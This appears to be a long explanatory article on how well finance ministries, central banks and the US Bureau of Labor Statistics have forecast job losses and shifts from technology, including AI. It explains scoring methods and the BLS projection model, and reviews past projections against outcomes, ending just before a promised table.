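# How well finance ministries and central banks have forecast technological labor disruption

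## What official bodies forecast about technology and jobs, and how to score it

Technological labor disruption is the loss, creation and reshuffling of jobs that follows when employers adopt new machines or software. Governments have published statements about it since the 1950s, at first about automatic machinery and early computers, later about microelectronics, and now about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these statements include numbers and dates, and enough time has passed to compare a good number of them with what happened. The comparison takes some care because the bodies that make them have different roles and use words like "forecast" and "projection" loosely, and because a number can be badly wrong on one measure but fairly accurate on another.

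### The institutions and what they publish

A finance ministry plans a government's taxes and spending, and both depend on how the economy will do. In the United States, the Treasury forecasts the economy with the Office of Management and Budget and the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), a small group of economists who advise the president. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* uses the three bodies' common nickname, the "Troika". The CEA also writes the annual *Economic Report of the President*.

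In *Office for Budget Responsibility*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore (2026) described Britain's economic forecasts as the responsibility of the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which was set up in 2010. The OBR publishes a forecast twice a year. The latest, in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* of October 2026, runs five years ahead and represents the view of the three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee. The law also requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year.

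The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts the economy ten years ahead for the US Congress, mainly to inform its own budget projections (CBO 2025). Central banks forecast over shorter periods. The US Federal Reserve's published forecasts of output growth and inflation can be compared with CBO's at two years but not at five.

All these forecasts account for technology mostly through productivity, meaning output per hour worked. In its February 2026 outlook, for example, CBO expected wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth, and it projected unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2026 and 4.2 percent in 2032. Unemployment could be 4.2 percent with almost any amount of upheaval among occupations, so readers need other sources to learn what the government expected to happen to typists or welders.

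That is why this section includes the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which sets neither budgets nor interest rates. BLS mainly measures the labor market, but it also publishes ten-year employment projections for about 800 occupations across about 300 industries, and policymakers, economists and students choosing careers use them (Wyatt 2010, *Evaluating the 1996-2006 Projections*). No other official source in this history is so detailed. BLS says in *Occupational Projections Evaluation* that every comparable set of occupational projections derives in some way from its own. BLS also evaluates its projections in its own journal a decade or so later. In *A century of the Monthly Labor Review*, the journalist David Wessel (2015) called the projections brave and found the evaluations more impressive.

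### Forecast, projection, scenario, exposure estimate

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, so it can be checked against the outcome, but two forecasters with the same beliefs can publish different numbers. The Federal Reserve's recent forecasts give the most likely outcome, while CBO aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes. If both saw a modest chance of very large job losses and little chance of equally large gains, CBO's forecast would be more pessimistic.

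A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held. BLS says in its August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, that its figures "are not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". They assume, among other things, that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. One can still score a projection against the outcome, but a miss may come from the assumptions or from the reasoning based on them, and either error can harm people who relied on the projection to choose a trade.

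Labels such as "forecast" and "scenario" are unreliable, so it is better to go by what a document commits its authors to. CBO calls its economic figures a forecast, yet it has to assume that current law will generally stay in place, including a scheduled cut in a tax deduction from $40,000 to $10,000 after 2029. The OBR's central forecast likewise takes stated government policy as given. A BLS staff poster, *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, describes the agency's projections as "a potential scenario".

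A scenario describes a possible path, not necessarily the likely one. In March 2026 the OBR published four unemployment scenarios alongside its central forecast and called one of them "technological displacement". If that path never materializes, the OBR will not have been wrong. Scenarios can still be given a weaker check, on whether events stayed within their range and whether the mechanism worked as described. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) checks the scenarios from July 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, in this way. The central scenario had captured the short-term economic damage reasonably well but missed the later inflation.

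An exposure estimate measures how much of a job's work a technology could do. It does not predict when employment will change or in which direction. BLS introduced one in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into four groups from low to very high. It combines three measures of what AI could in theory do with two measures of how people actually use it. BLS cautions that the categories are not, among other things, forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, or estimates of worker replacement. Its own projections support this caution. They show jobs growing between 2024 and 2034 in all four quartiles of an exposure ranking described in the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research*.

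An exposure estimate can be tested against job numbers only after someone infers from it that exposed occupations will shrink. Broady, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, grouped occupations by the automation-risk scores that the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had given them, and compared changes in employment and pay between 2019 and 2024. Such a test requires someone to choose the dates and the expected direction of change, and Frey and Osborne may fairly object to those choices.

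### Displacement and unemployment

Much confusion in this history comes from treating displacement and technological unemployment as the same prediction. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines, whatever happens to total employment. Technological unemployment is a rise in overall unemployment because new jobs do not make up for the displaced ones.

*Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, which Marlar wrote for BLS, summarizes a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that separates three effects of automation. It takes tasks away from workers, as online booking sites did to travel agents. It makes people more productive at the tasks they keep (a lawyer with a word processor drafts briefs faster), which can raise demand for their labor. It also creates new tasks, such as writing the software. Whether employment rises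 or falls depends on the sum of these effects, and theory alone can't predict which will happen. A technology that is only slightly better than the workers it replaces may be the worst case, because it displaces them without making anyone much richer.

The latest BLS figures are essentially a forecast of displacement. In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS projects that office and administrative support occupations will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, with automation as a main reason, while total employment grows by 5.9 million. BLS's method cannot project technological unemployment, because it assumes approximately full employment in the final year.

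The OBR's displacement scenario includes technological unemployment. New technology replaces workers, and the equilibrium unemployment rate, which is the rate the economy returns to after booms and slumps, settles at 5.5 percent instead of the 4.1 percent in the central forecast. Output stays the same because those still in work produce more, but the gain goes to profits rather than pay. The OBR classes this as structural unemployment, the kind that more spending or lower interest rates would not cure.

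Wessel recalls that in 1964 a group of well-known academics predicted mass unemployment from machines that would need little human help. They were wrong about unemployment, but factory work did give way to other work, and a forecast of only that shift would have been accurate. Wessel also notes that in the spring of 2015, 15 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 were not working. Many such men do not count as unemployed, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. A forecast of the unemployment rate can therefore be correct even while technology, or something else, pushes people out of the labor force.

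### Measuring the error

The simplest score is the error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. A positive error means the forecast was too high. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO, 2023) gives an example. In January 2017, CBO expected economic growth to average 2.2 percent over two years. Growth averaged 2.6 percent, so the error was −0.4 percentage points.

The average error across many forecasts measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction. It can be small even when individual forecasts are far off, because large misses on either side cancel out. CBO's two-year forecasts of the unemployment rate since 1980 have an average error of almost exactly zero, but their average miss, ignoring sign, is 0.7 percentage points. CBO's preferred measure of accuracy is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It gives more weight to big misses,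 and its square equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so it reflects both bias and scatter.

The same measure shows roughly how large an effect would have to be before it could be detected. CBO's root mean square error for average growth over five years is 1.2 percentage points, so its 2023 forecast of 1.9 percent came with a two-in-three chance that growth would fall between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. A technology that added half a point a year to growth would have a major economic effect, but that effect would be well within the forecast's usual margin of error.

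The effect of a forecast's horizon, the time between the forecast and the date it concerns, depends on what is being forecast. CBO's unemployment forecasts are less accurate at five years than at two, but its inflation forecasts are more accurate, because a five-year average smooths out shocks that nobody could have timed. BLS projects ten years ahead, which suits technologies that spread slowly, but by the time a projection can be checked, most people have forgotten it.

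For occupations, the first check is often whether the job grew or shrank as projected. In 1997 BLS projected that the number of crossing guards would fall by 9.2 percent over a decade, but it rose by 14.5 percent. The projection was wrong on direction and far off in percentage terms, but the error was only about 14,000 jobs in an economy of well over 100 million. A fair evaluation should specify whether it measures direction, percentage error or the number of jobs.

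A score also needs a benchmark. BLS has no rival projections to compare with its own, so it uses naive benchmarks, which are simple rules that an elaborate method should beat most of the time. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* lists four. The benchmark for the size of the economy extends CBO's estimate of past potential growth for another ten years. The benchmarks for labor force participation and industry employment extend the previous decade's linear trend. The benchmark for occupations holds each occupation's share of total employment constant.

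Imagine an economy with three occupations. The numbers are shares of all jobs, in percent.

| Occupation | Base year | Official projection | Outcome | Official miss | "No change" miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50 | 44 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Nurses | 30 | 35 | 42 | 7 | 12 |
| Drivers | 20 | 21 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 100 | **14** | **24** |

The score is the sum of the absolute misses, so lower is better. The official projection scores 14 and the naive rule 24, a reduction in error of ten points, or about 42 percent. Half of each score is the number of jobs in every hundred that would have to change occupation for the forecast to match the outcome, which is seven for the official projection and twelve for the naive rule. The margin is much narrower in BLS's own latest scorecard.

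The naive score of 24 is also useful because it measures how much the mix of jobs actually changed. When the mix changes little over a decade, the score is small and a skilled forecaster can improve on it only slightly. A method can beat the naive forecast overall and still do worse for particular occupations. The official projection had drivers' share of jobs rising, but it fell, and the naive forecast was closer.

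Errors in shares always add up to zero when one keeps the signs (here +4, −7 and +3), so their average can't reveal bias. One has to check whether the errors follow a pattern, for instance whether forecasters overestimated the jobs that machines could do. In the example they overestimated clerks and drivers, which would suggest a tendency to understate displacement if it happened decade after decade. The score also ignores the total number of jobs. If the base year had 1,000 jobs, the official projection was 1,100, and the outcome was 900, the score would still be 14, even though there might be mass unemployment.

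The outcomes used to score forecasts also need care because they are estimates too. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), a chapter of the CEA's annual report, notes that in the first quarter of 2025 US output shrank when measured by spending but grew by 1.0 percent when measured by income, though the two figures should be equal. Changes in occupations are hard to track because statisticians redraw the categories. When BLS evaluated its 2012–22 projections, it kept only occupations whose codes matched one to one, so it probably dropped some jobs that technology had transformed, split or merged. For 2014–24, it built a mapping that kept all occupations.

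### What limits any verdict

Since the 1950s there have been perhaps four technological shocks large enough to test forecasters: factory automation, microelectronics, the personal computer with the internet, and AI, which is still under way. BLS now issues projections every year, but those for 2025–35 and 2026–36 share nine years, so a surprise in 2030 would cause errors in both. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005), an outside assessment, also had too few cases, because it covered a single target year and so could not describe an average forecast. Including more institutions adds less evidence than their number suggests, because CBO, the administration and private forecasters tend to make their large overestimates in the same periods. BLS staff also say that their methods suit gradual change and "are not designed for extremely rapid structural change", so a good record over decades of gradual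 change would be weak evidence of how well those methods would forecast an abrupt change from AI.

Policy responds to forecasts, too. If a ministry warns of job losses, and the legislature then pays for retraining or the central bank cuts interest rates, the losses may never come, and the warning will look wrong because policymakers acted on it. This problem affects CBO especially because it has to assume current law. In early 2009 it published a growth forecast that assumed no new stimulus, while private forecasters had already allowed for some. Congress passed a large package shortly afterwards. The OBR calls later changes in policy "the rule rather than the exception". Judging the original forecast properly would require knowing what would have happened without those changes, which nobody can observe.

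Recessions can also affect employment much more than technology does. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) reports that the severity of the 2007–09 recession made the projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010 hard to evaluate. BLS prepared its 2008–18 projections during that recession, while employment was still falling, and attributes part of their error to an unusually long recovery. It did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections, because of the pandemic. For output and the unemployment rate, BLS tries to remove the effect of the business cycle by using CBO's estimates of what the economy would have produced at full employment, but it makes no such correction for the number of clerks.

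The OBR's scenarios show how hard it is to distinguish an ordinary downturn from technological displacement as events unfold. In its central forecast of March 2026, a downturn raises unemployment to a peak of about 5.3 percent that year. In its displacement scenario, technology raises the equilibrium rate to 5.5 percent. No labor market survey could reliably distinguish those figures in 2026. The difference appears only later, when unemployment either falls back towards 4.1 percent or stays high, and another recession in the meantime would hide it again.

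## How occupational projections are built and how they treat AI

BLS economists project employment in individual occupations last. They start by projecting how many people will want to work ten years from now, and they complete four more steps before estimating how many of those people will be typists. The order matters to anyone looking for an official view of AI and jobs because BLS fixes the total number of jobs near the beginning and accounts for most effects of particular technologies near the end.

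### From population to occupations

In its *Handbook of Methods*, BLS describes six steps, which have changed little since the late 1970s. The first step is to project the labor force. The Census Bureau projects the population from assumptions about births, deaths and migration. BLS divides that population into groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, then multiplies the size of each group by p, the projected share of the group that will be working or looking for work. To project p, BLS smooths its past values, converts them to ln(p/(1 − p)), extends the result along a straight line and converts back. The conversion keeps the projected share between zero and 100 percent.

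In the second step, BLS enters its labor force projection into a model of the whole economy that it licenses from S&P Global. The model projects gross domestic product (GDP) and its main components, such as consumer spending and investment. BLS sets some of the most important inputs itself, including labor productivity growth, and treats the labor force as the main limit on economic growth.

In the third step, the economists divide that spending among products. If a shop marks up a sweater by $10 and sells it for $20, they count $10 as textiles and $10 as retail trade, to separate the mill's output from the shop's.

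The fourth step works out what every industry must produce to meet that demand, including what industries sell to one another. Cars need steel, for example, and making steel takes electricity. BLS uses two tables. The "use" table, B, shows what each industry buys per dollar of its own output, and the "make" table, D, shows which industries produce each product. If e is the list of final purchases and g is the output of each industry, then

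g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the whole chain of inputs, inputs to those inputs, and so on.

In the fifth step, BLS estimates the hours of labor each industry needs from the industry's output, its wages relative to its prices, and a trend representing technological change. It then divides those hours by the length of the working week to get the number of jobs, which must add up across industries to the total from the second step.

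Occupations appear only in the sixth step. For each industry, BLS projects a staffing pattern, which is each occupation's share of the industry's workforce. If insurers are projected to employ 1,000 people and 20 percent of them are claims adjusters, the projection for that industry is 200 adjusters. BLS then adds up the adjusters in every industry, plus any who are self-employed, to get the published figure.

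### Where an analyst can enter a new technology

BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, which has called AI "Super Intelligence or SI" since November 2026, describes two ways a technology can affect projected employment. It can make an industry's workers more productive, so that the industry needs fewer of them for a given output. Analysts consider this in step five, when they compare the productivity growth implied by their figures with its history and can change the number of jobs if they think an industry will depart from its past. A technology can also change an industry's staffing pattern, which analysts project in step six. The BLS handbook also lets analysts account for less direct effects by revising what people buy or what an industry uses to make its product, such as more computing services per dollar of insurance.

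Analysts make most of their judgments about AI when they project staffing patterns. They read articles, interview experts and study past data, and sort the changes they expect into five types: a change in what an industry produces, outsourcing of tasks to other firms, higher productivity in an occupation, a shift of tasks to another occupation, and automation. BLS publishes a one-line reason for each change. In the 2024–34 round, for example, it lowered database administrators' projected share because of automation and because other roles were absorbing their tasks.

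The occupational shares in an industry must add up to 100 percent, so cutting one occupation's share raises the others. Suppose an analyst decides that software will cut adjusters from 20 percent of the insurers' 1,000 jobs to 15 percent. The other occupations then rise from 80 percent to 85, which gives them 50 more jobs and leaves the insurers' total at 1,000. BLS reviews the rescaled shares to catch unintended changes, but if the analysts believe that the insurers will employ 50 fewer people, they have to go back to step five and lower the industry's total. Those 50 jobs are then added to other industries, because the total for the economy is already fixed.

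### Why the method cannot produce technological unemployment

BLS assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. By this it means that unemployment will be at the rate consistent with stable inflation, with none caused by a slump. Call that rate u and the labor force L. Total employment, N, is then roughly

N = L(1 − u)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects total employment with a formula that does not include productivity. The formula is only approximate, because BLS counts jobs and some people have two. Output is total employment multiplied by output per worker, so if AI doubled output per worker, projected output would double and total employment would not change. The later steps only divide that total among industries and occupations. If an analyst assumed that software would replace every clerk in the country by 2035, the projection would still show the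 same number of jobs, with the clerks' jobs spread among other occupations.

BLS could get a different total in two ways, but either way it would have to assume the result. It could assume a higher u, much as the OBR did in its displacement scenario, which would make technological unemployment an input to the projection. Or it could lower L, on the view that displaced workers will stop looking for jobs. But BLS projects participation mainly by continuing past trends, so a sudden withdrawal from the labor force would show up in its projections only after it had begun.

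The assumption is reasonable because people use these figures to choose careers and plan training courses, and nobody can know whether 2035 will be a boom year or a recession. It also puts every round of projections at the same point in the business cycle, which makes them easier to compare. But it means the projected job total can't be used to judge whether AI will cause mass unemployment. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) set the latest projections against "all the talk of an AI job apocalypse". The figures for individual occupations are relevant to that fear, but projected overall job growth would have been much the same whatever BLS believed about AI.

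### Technology at its historical pace

The other main assumption is that productivity and technology will advance about as they have in the past. The data already reflect decades of automation, so when BLS extends past trends, it also extends automation's effects on jobs. BLS points out that the projections combine all the influences on employment and cannot isolate the effect of a single technology such as AI.

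In the technical note to its August 2026 release, BLS writes that if technology advances much faster than it has in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results", because the historical relationships they rely on would probably no longer hold.

The note also covers how BLS might handle faster progress. BLS could assume higher productivity growth, but if the increase were the same in every industry, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same, because the method assumes full employment. If AI raised productivity much more in insurance than in nursing homes, jobs would shift between them, and the method could represent that. BLS says it has no data on how unequal the gains would be, so it keeps to the historical pattern and avoids adjustments it considers "highly speculative".

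For particular occupations, BLS does adjust for technologies that have not yet affected the data, but "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change". To look for AI's effects, BLS staff used exposure scores published by academic researchers, then studied the highest-scoring occupations more closely. The research covered large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as well as image and video generation and AI agents. According to BLS, most of the resulting changes were in computing, the arts and media, business, sales, office work and legal services. In some cases, analysts adjusted or removed factors already in the projections instead of adding new ones.

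### The 2025–35 projections

In its latest projections, released on August 27, 2026, BLS expects employment to grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is a gain of 5.9 million, or 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Based on the method BLS uses, the slowdown appears to come from the labor force rather than from a forecast about AI. Axios attributes it to an aging population and cites reports that lower immigration is contributing.

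AI matters more to how those jobs are distributed. BLS projects that office and administrative support occupations will lose 752,100 jobs, a fall of 4.0 percent and the largest of any major group, and gives automation, including AI, as a likely cause. Employment is projected to fall by 1.4 percent in sales occupations and 0.4 percent in production occupations. Computer and mathematical occupations are projected to grow by 7.3 percent, largely because BLS expects businesses to keep adopting digital tools and AI. Within that group, employment of data scientists grows by 34.6 percent. The industry that includes data centers adds 120,400 jobs, and demand for electricity, partly from AI, raises employment at power companies. But the largest source of new jobs is private healthcare and social assistance, which adds more than 2.2 million, about 37 percent of the total.

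The projected loss of 752,100 office jobs understates how much change BLS has built into its projection. The figures imply that the group had about 18.8 million jobs in 2025, or 11 percent of the total. If the group kept that share, as the naive benchmark for occupations assumes, it would grow by 3.5 percent, in line with total employment. BLS projects about 1.4 million fewer office jobs than that in 2035. The projected job loss is still gradual, at about 0.4 percent a year, and leaves office workers with roughly 10 percent of all jobs in 2035.

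BLS projects that employment in some smaller occupations will fall much faster. The trade publication TechInformed highlighted word processors and typists, down 34 percent, and telephone operators, down nearly 28 percent. It noted that BLS does not attribute all of these declines to AI. Automated phone systems explain the drop in telephone operators, for example, and several technologies are replacing data entry workers.

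### One occupation through three rounds

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), by three BLS economists, shows how the agency's analysts turn reasoning about AI into numbers. Its case studies come from the 2023–33 projections, which BLS finished in mid-2024. One covers claims adjusters, examiners and investigators, who assess damage and decide what an insurer should pay. Insurers had already begun to photograph damaged property with drones instead of sending someone. AI could now analyze the photographs and draft a first estimate of the payout, as adjusters traditionally did, and summarize policies and other documents. BLS concluded that insurers would need fewer adjusters for the same work and projected that employment would fall 4.4 percent, from 345,200 jobs to 330,000.

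BLS put the reasoning more strongly in the next round. Its one-line explanation for the adjusters' falling share is that software and AI "will automate much of this work". But the projected fall was only 5.1 percent. In the current round, according to BLS's *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, it is from 376,100 jobs to 355,500, or about 5 percent. Since total employment grows, that puts the occupation almost 9 percent below where it would be with a constant share of all jobs. Natural disasters may also create some extra demand for adjusters. Even so, it is a small number to attach to the automation of "much" of a job, and it shows what conservative adjustment means in practice. (The occupation's employment was also higher in 2025 than in 2023, so the projected level for 2035 is above the level from which BLS first projected a decline.)

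BLS deals with the uncertainty partly by revising its projections every year. The table shows the projected percentage change in employment in three successive rounds. The figures come from the case studies, BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), and the latest release and occupational profiles. Some of the latest figures are rounded to whole percentages.

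| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +4.0 | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| Software developers | +17.9 | +15.8 | +10 |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0 | −5.5 | −5 |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4 | −5.1 | −5 |

The projection for software developers has changed most. Machovec and colleagues accepted that AI was well suited to developers' tasks, but they argued that cheaper software could increase demand for it and saw no clear evidence that productivity gains would outweigh this effect. At the time, BLS projected that there would be almost 2 million developers in 2033. It now projects fewer than 1.9 million in 2035. Slower growth in total employment explains little of such a large revision. BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists reasons why demand should be strong, including AI, but does not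 explain why projected growth has fallen so far.

### The AI exposure categories

BLS used five outside sources, three of them theoretical, to build the AI exposure categories it published alongside the new projections. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities jobs require. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had people and GPT-4 judge whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang asked an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the same question.

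The other two sources use records of what people do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, at the AI company Anthropic, matched work-related uses of its Claude models to occupational tasks. They gave more weight to tasks that people tended to hand over to the model than to those they did with its help. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft did something similar with its Copilot assistant and accounted for how often it succeeded. Neither source shows who was using the AI, so a tenant's conversation about a contract may count toward lawyers' exposure.

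To combine these, BLS converts each score to a percentile rank among occupations. It then takes the median rank on the theoretical measures and the median rank on the usage measures, and an algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four categories. For example, an occupation that ranks at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70 on the theoretical measures and at 0.80 and 0.60 on the usage measures has medians of 0.85 and 0.70. BLS had to estimate 211 of the 4,155 scores because a source did not cover the occupation.

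The categories are based on ranks, so they show only which occupations are more exposed than others. If AI became twice as capable at every job, no occupation would change category. The theoretical measures also reflect what AI could do by mid-2023, three years before BLS published the categories, and most of the sources leave out image and video generation. All five treat a job as a set of separate tasks, although one task that AI cannot do may be a bottleneck for the rest.

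The categories also don't separate jobs that AI might take over from jobs it might make more productive. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the "very high" group. They include customer service representatives, who BLS projects will lose 141,800 jobs, and web developers, whose employment it projects will grow by nearly 4 percent. They also include personal financial advisors, for whom BLS projected 17.1 percent growth in the 2023–33 round, reasoning that the population is aging and that older clients with complicated finances prefer a human advisor. Analysts' views about demand can therefore affect a projection more than exposure does.

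### The case for caution and the case against it

BLS defends its approach mainly by pointing out that technology has usually changed occupations gradually in the past, because employers and workers need time to fit new tools into their work. It says the assumption that change will continue at its historical pace "has generally proven strong". Analysts who adjust for every promising invention will also make mistakes, and Machovec and colleagues give truck drivers as an example. In the 2010s many people expected autonomous vehicles to replace them. BLS made no adjustment, because it judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay this. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. A projection that had followed the speculation could have discouraged people from entering a growing occupation.

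Their other historical example is less reassuring. In the early 2000s, BLS expected digital cameras to displace film and lowered its projection for photographic process workers before any decline had appeared in the data. It projected that employment would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, but employment fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. Machovec and colleagues present this as a success for the research, and BLS did get the direction right. But it projected only about a third of the loss, even though digital cameras were already replacing film ones and the path of the technology was unusually clear. Two examples chosen by BLS staff can't establish how the method usually performs, but they do suggest that caution protects against false alarms while leading BLS to underestimate some real declines.

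That drawback would be greatest with a technology that spreads quickly, because convincing evidence of job losses tends to arrive only after the losses have begun. A rule that waits for such evidence may also be late to recognize new kinds of work, so its errors need not all go in one direction. Leaving the historical differences between industries unadjusted is also a guess about AI, although one that other people can reproduce and check. BLS could keep that guess as its main projection and publish a second one with faster and less even productivity growth. The second projection would be unreliable, but users could at least see which occupations depend most on the assumption.

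The assumption also affects the states, which use the national figures to make their own projections. Those projections help determine what training gets funded. In *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, the Oregon Employment Department adopts the BLS view that change will be gradual and that displacement will take longer than technologists expect. If that view is wrong about AI, both the national and state projections will be wrong. Annual revisions will correct the published numbers, but too late for a student who chose a software degree when projected growth was 17.9 percent.

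## Occupational projections compared with what happened

BLS published its first numerical projections in 1960, and its staff and a few outside researchers have since compared many rounds with what happened. Those comparisons cover the arrival of the microcomputer, the internet and online retailing, so they show how well BLS's methods worked when analysts could only vaguely foresee a technology ten years ahead.

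### Five rounds from 1960 to 1995

*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) reviewed five rounds of projections with target years between 1970 and 1995. Rosenthal, who ran the BLS office that produces them, concluded that they had not become more accurate despite better data and more elaborate models.

In every round, BLS correctly projected that farm work would shrink and that all the other broad groups, such as clerical and service workers, would grow. Rosenthal called this "no major feat". Detailed occupations are a harder test. In the table, the average error is the percentage gap between projected and actual employment in an occupation, ignoring sign.

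| Round | Occupations checked | Direction right | Average error | Direction wrong | Projected to grow but shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 | 84% | 20.8% | 12 | 11 |
| 1970–80 | 64 | 78% | 22.4% | 14 | 12 |
| 1980–90 | 132 | 81% | 21.1% | 25 | 24 |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 72% | 24.0% | 96 | 80 |

The last round looks worst partly because BLS could check many more occupations, including small ones. Errors averaged 10 to 15 percent for occupations with more than half a million workers, but 26 to 32 percent for the smallest.

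In 127 of the 147 cases where BLS got the direction wrong, it had projected growth and the occupation shrank. Some imbalance is inevitable when a forecaster projects growth for nearly every occupation, but BLS projected too few declines. It projected only 39 among the 500 occupations in its 1984–95 round, and at least 80 of the 348 it later checked had shrunk. Total employment grew by 22 percent, more than the 15 percent BLS had expected, so a weak economy can't explain the missed declines. Rosenthal wrote that there seemed to have been "a reluctance to project employment declines". BLS changed its procedures and projected 125 declines in its 1996–2006 round.

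Some of the apparent errors may exist only because statisticians redrew the occupational categories during the projection period. Almost half of the 24 occupations that seem to have shrunk unexpectedly in the 1980s grew between 1983 and 1990 in another BLS series.

### The 1981 projections and the microcomputer

In August 1981 BLS published projections for 1990. Bishop and Carter (1991), two researchers at Cornell University, evaluated them in BLS's own journal before BLS had done so. Their paper, *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, compared the growth projected between 1978 and 1990 in BLS's low-growth version with actual growth between 1978 and 1989. The projection of total employment growth was almost exactly right, at 22.5 percent compared with an actual 22.1 percent, but the projected mix of jobs was less accurate.

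| Occupational group | Projected growth | Actual growth | Error in jobs (projection minus outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 20.3% | 56.7% | −3.4 million |
| Professionals | 25.3% | 42.3% | −1.9 million |
| Clerical and administrative support | 23.6% | 18.4% | +0.8 million |
| Machine operators | 14.1% | −10.0% | +2.2 million |

BLS had expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to make up 28 percent of employment growth, but they made up 52 percent. Machine and transport operatives, laborers, farm laborers and service workers contributed 9 percent of the growth, compared with the 34 percent BLS had projected. Technology was probably not the only cause. Bishop and Carter also blamed the trade deficit, since imports replaced the output of many American machine operators.

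Rosenthal's figures contradict Bishop and Carter's on managerial jobs. He has these jobs growing by only 12 percent between 1980 and 1990, less than BLS projected, but the change of categories meant that BLS could check only 19 percent of the occupations in that round. Bishop and Carter's figure is more convincing because they found growth of more than 50 percent in both a household survey and an employer survey.

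They also tested a much simpler method. They took each group's share of employment in 1972 and 1980 and assumed that it would go on changing at the same percentage rate. If s₇₂ and s₈₀ are the two shares, the projected share for 1989 is

s₈₉ = s₈₀ × (s₈₀ / s₇₂)^(9/8)

because the trend covers eight years and the projection nine. After rescaling the shares to add up to 100 percent, they found an average error of 6.5 percent. The average error for BLS was 13.3 percent.

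That comparison is a little unfair to BLS, whose projection started from 1978 and so covered two more years. Compared with assuming that every group grows at the same rate, the BLS projection reduced the average error by 37 percent and the trend method reduced it by about half. The trend method also benefited from luck. Unemployment was high in 1980, and downturns eliminate more factory jobs than office jobs, so the trend up to that year exaggerated the underlying shift towards professional work. The shift then happened to speed up in the 1980s, which brought the exaggerated trend closer to the outcome. When Bishop and Carter corrected for the business cycle, which should have improved the method, its average error rose to 8.4 percent.

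BLS had earlier relied more on trends, extending the changes between the 1950 and 1960 censuses. Its projections for 1975 and 1980 had 59 and 45 percent less error than the equal-growth rule. It then switched to a new survey of employers that covered far more occupations. By 1981 most states and industries had been through only one wave of the survey, too few to show a trend, so BLS assumed that most staffing patterns would stay the same.

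This helps explain the error for clerical work. If banks employ the same proportion of clerks in 1990 as in 1978, their clerical jobs will grow as fast as banking. But offices were about to need fewer clerks for the same amount of work as they adopted microcomputers. Businesses had bought only 600,000 of these by 1980, and IBM introduced its Personal Computer in the same month that BLS published the projections.

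Bishop and Carter's trend projections missed this too, and by more. Clerical work's share of employment had risen slightly during the 1970s, and their cycle-adjusted projection was that clerical jobs would grow by 19.7 percent between 1980 and 1989. They grew by 10.7 percent, so the projection was about 1.5 million jobs too high. Past data could not have shown the effect of computers, which few offices yet owned. To do better, an analyst would have had to guess how quickly offices would buy them and how much clerical work each would save. According to Bishop and Carter, BLS staff saw projecting big changes in staffing patterns as "going out on a limb".

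In its 1984–95 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) anticipated a relative decline in clerical work too early. It projected that clerical jobs would grow by 11 percent and total employment by 15 percent. Clerical jobs actually grew by 21 percent, almost as fast as total employment.

The large losses came later. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of word processors and typists fell from about 271,000 to 53,000. Handel (2022), in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributes this to the continuing effects of the microcomputer revolution that began in the early 1980s. Savage (2026), in *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*, reports that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million twenty years later. A prediction in 1981 that computers would eliminate much of this work would have been right, but it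 would have looked wrong for about two decades.

### The projections for 2000, 2018 and 2024

BLS commissioned an outside evaluation of its 1989 projections for 2000. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) compared them with naive benchmarks, and BLS has since adopted a similar test. The table shows the sum of the absolute errors in employment shares, in percentage points, for BLS and for the no-change rule. Stekler and Thomas published half of this sum, so we doubled their figures.

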